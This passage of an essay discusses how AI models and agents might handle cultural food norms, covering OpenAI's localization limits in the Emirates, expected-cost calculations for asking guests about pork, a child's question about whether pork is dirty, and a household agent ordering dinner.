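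The exception for legal compliance is also wide. An Emirati ruler can issue laws by decree, so a government that wants something removed can often make removal a legal requirement. Users are then protected mainly by the duty to tell them about the omission. Before OpenAI published these limits, The Preamble's *The Myth of “Democratic AI”* warned that localization could come to mean reflecting governments' preferences instead of protecting universal rights. OpenAI has since answered part of that criticism for its consumer products, but it has not explained how it would distinguish a cultural norm from a government's wish when the government is the only party it is dealing with.

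There is a case for working with such governments anyway. Axios described customization as important to countries choosing between American and Chinese systems, and a refusal might send the Emirates to a supplier that discloses less. Users who dislike the restrictions can also run open models on their own computers. However, OpenAI has a financial reason to be accommodating, because an investment fund backed by G42 bought a stake in the company in 2025.

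The partnership has grown since then. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* that a subsidiary of G42 signed a five-year agreement in November to bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools. In a separate pilot, the models help officials check food imports against Abu Dhabi's regulations. Officials can trace each assessment to a written rule, and they make the final decision. This use is much easier to defend, because the government has the authority to set import regulations and anyone can check a model's answer against them. There is no comparable text for what residents consider fit to eat, though an assistant in a school will need some view of that.

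### Four policies and a dinner

Within the limits its developer sets, an assistant could handle cultural differences by giving everyone the same default, adapting to the culture it infers from clues such as language or location, asking the user, or offering options that suit different people. The table shows what each policy might produce for four requests.

| Request | Same default | Infer the culture | Ask | Offer options |
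|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner for 12 colleagues | Roast chicken for everyone | Roast pork in Madrid, biryani in Karachi | "Is there anything your guests don't eat?" | A buffet with labelled ingredients |
| Recipe for horse or grasshoppers | The recipe, or a refusal if the default treats the animal as inedible | The recipe in French, a warning in English | "Are you sure you want to eat that?" | The recipe, with beef or prawns as a substitute |
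| A child asks whether pork is dirty | "No, it's safe" | "No" in Spanish, "yes" in Arabic | "Did somebody tell you that?" | What different families believe |
| An agent orders food for a mixed household | The most popular dish nearby | Dishes that match the surnames on the account | What each person eats | A separate dish for each person |

The dinner is the simplest case to work out. Suppose each of the 12 guests independently has a 5% chance of avoiding pork. The chance that none of them avoids it is 0.95^12, or 54%, so the chance that at least one does is 46%. Suppose also that asking the host a question causes 1 unit of inconvenience and always reveals whether a guest avoids pork, while serving the wrong meal causes 10 units. For a menu built around pork, the expected inconvenience is as follows.

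| Guests | Chance that at least one avoids pork | Expected cost of not asking | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.98 | 1 |
| 3 | 14% | 1.4 | 1 |
| 6 | 26% | 2.6 | 1 |
| 12 | 46% | 4.6 | 1 |

On these assumptions, asking is worthwhile for any group of three or more but not for a single diner. The values assigned to a question and a wrong meal are invented, and somebody who thinks a wrong meal is only twice as bad as a question would not ask even for 12 guests, because not asking would be, on average, only 0.92 times as bad as asking.

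The calculation also treats offending five guests as no worse than offending one. Counting each wrong meal separately gives an expected 0.6 wrong meals, for an expected loss of 6. This figure is correct even if the guests' diets aren't independent, which is useful because colleagues often share a religion. If either all 12 guests avoided pork or none did, there would be a 5% chance of 12 wrong meals, which is still 0.6 on average.

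Pork is also only one of the things a guest might refuse. If each guest had a 20% chance of avoiding something on the menu, the chance that at least one guest would is 93%. The host could cover all the possibilities with one question but may not know the answers, so a better assistant would draft an invitation that asks guests to mention anything they don't eat. This wording works better than "let us know if you're vegetarian" because it leaves room for rules that neither the host nor the assistant has thought of.

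Instead of asking, the assistant could choose a menu that suits almost everyone. Leaving out pork is a small restriction and removes the risk in the example. But if the assistant also leaves out all other meat, shellfish, alcohol and, for Jains, onions and potatoes, the menu becomes dull for the guests, possibly to accommodate people who aren't coming. A buffet with accurate labels reduces this problem, although some guests will not eat vegetables cooked in a pan that has held pork.

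### A recipe, a child and a shared kitchen

A user who asks for a horse stew recipe has already decided to treat horse as food, so the assistant has no reason to guess the user's culture. The user might be a French cook living in Leeds, who would learn nothing new from a warning based on British attitudes. OpenAI similarly says its models should write a business plan for a tobacco company without first raising ethical objections. An assistant can supply a horse recipe without endorsing eating horse, just as a library can lend a French cookbook without endorsing it.

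The assistant should add facts that any cook would want. Vets give many horses phenylbutazone, a painkiller that makes their meat unfit for people, so the meat has to come from a legal supplier. California bans the sale of horsemeat for people to eat. People with shellfish allergies can react to grasshoppers. These facts hold whether or not the user or the assistant approves of the dish. If the user then asked whether it was wrong to eat horses, the assistant would have to describe how people disagree about it.

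The child's question is harder because "dirty" can mean that something carries germs or that a religion considers it unclean. An assistant that answers only "no" may seem to be telling a Muslim child that her parents are wrong. If it answers "yes", it states a falsehood about hygiene, which the child may repeat to a classmate eating a ham sandwich. Giving different answers in Spanish and Arabic would also break OpenAI's rule on localization, because it would change a fact to suit the language.

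OpenAI's example of a child's question is about the tooth fairy. The model should reply that some people believe in her and some don't, since a parent may be listening with a child. That kind of answer suits the religious part of the question about pork but not the part about germs. A reasonable answer would be that pork is safe when cooked properly, that many Muslim and Jewish families don't eat it because of their religion, and that other families do. The assistant could then suggest that the child ask her parents what their family does.

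A devout parent could object that this answer presents God's law as a family habit, and a secular parent might prefer one that did not send the child back to the family's rules. No wording will satisfy both, but this answer gives neither parent a false statement to correct, and it leaves religious teaching to the people responsible for the child. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets principles for users aged 13 to 17, but children who wonder whether pork is dirty are often younger.

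A wrong guess can do more damage when the assistant is an agent, which acts for its user as well as writing replies. In a household where a Hindu grandmother is vegetarian, her son eats beef and his wife is Muslim, the son might tell an agent to order dinner on Friday for up to £60. If it orders beef burgers for everyone, it has spent the money before anybody can object, and the two women never saw the conversation.

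OpenAI wants agents to agree in advance with the user on what they may do, how much they may spend and when they must stop to ask. They should minimize side effects for other people as well as for the user, and prefer actions they can undo. So when the son sets up the household's agent, it should ask what each person eats, save the answers, and ask again only when somebody new joins the meals. The agent could then fill a basket and let him check it before paying, at least for the first order.

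Saving the answers also strengthens the case for asking a single diner, because one question can cover several meals. The expected loss from not asking is 0.5 for one meal but 1.5 for three, compared with 1 for a single question. This matters little for a user who would complain after the first mistake, since the agent could learn from the complaint. It matters more for a grandmother who leaves her food without complaining, because the agent would serve her the same dish the next week.

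Separate dishes may not solve the household's problem. Some vegetarians do not mind what others eat but do not allow beef in their kitchen, and in many Jewish homes dietary rules cover the plates and pans too. The agent needs to know what may come into the house as well as who eats what. If members of the household disagree about what may come in, the agent can point out that the son's order conflicts with what his mother has said, but it should leave the decision to them. It should not secretly change his dinner or hers.

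### The risks of guessing and of asking

A person's language and location are weak evidence of what they eat, though guessing from them is easy and sometimes right. Arabic speakers include Christians who eat pork, and a Hindi speaker may eat beef, avoid only beef, or eat no meat.

Names have the same problem. Imagine a company of 1,000 people, 50 of whom avoid pork. An assistant guesses from their names that 60 avoid it and is right about 35. It is wrong about the religion or diet of the other 25, and it misses 15 people who avoid pork, perhaps because they converted, married into another family or are vegetarian. If 12 people the assistant didn't flag come to dinner, there is still an 18% chance that at least one avoids pork. With the losses used earlier, serving pork without asking has an expected loss of 1.8, so the host should ask even when the guess is fairly good.

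A wrong guess does more harm when the assistant reveals it. A guest will probably never know why a buffet has chicken instead of ham, but a guest who eats pork and is given a special halal meal because of his surname will know exactly what was assumed about him. An agent may also pass the guess on to others. OpenAI counts sending sensitive user data to outside services as a side effect to avoid, and a restaurant can fill an order marked "no pork" without being told anyone's religion.

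What a person has said about herself is much better evidence than what an assistant infers from her group. In an OpenAI example, a user asks who is on the Giants' roster, and three teams have that name. The model may answer about the San Francisco team if it remembers that the user is a fan, but should not pick a team without any such clue. Similarly, an assistant can rely on a user's remark last month that she doesn't eat pork. If it knows only that she writes in Turkish, it should not assume that she avoids pork, though it might ask.

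Asking questions also has drawbacks. OpenAI warns that trivial questions waste users' time, and that people who must confirm every small step may start to approve everything automatically. The host might then click past the one question that mattered. OpenAI presents these as design judgments and gives no measurements of how many questions people will tolerate. Asking every user "Do you eat pork?" is harmless, but asking only those with certain names is insulting because it reveals a guess about them.

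When the risk is small, stating an assumption is often better than asking. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, OpenAI would rather the assistant answer about the city in New York and invite a correction than ask which Rochester the user means. An assistant could similarly draft the dinner menu and add, "I've assumed that everyone eats pork." Suppose that reading this note counts as a loss of 0.2 for the host and that hosts miss one in five mistakes. For one diner, the expected loss is 0.2 + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.3, less than from either asking or guessing silently. For 12 guests, it is 0.2 + (4.6 × 0.2) = 1.12, slightly more than from asking.

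The note works only if the assistant recognizes that it has made an assumption. A model that overlooks taboos it can describe, as those tested by He and colleagues often did, would put the roast on the menu without asking about pork or stating its assumption. Developers could instruct the assistant to always check dietary needs before planning a group meal. That would protect guests who avoid pork but would not help a host whose plan broke a rule about who may sit together or when people may eat.
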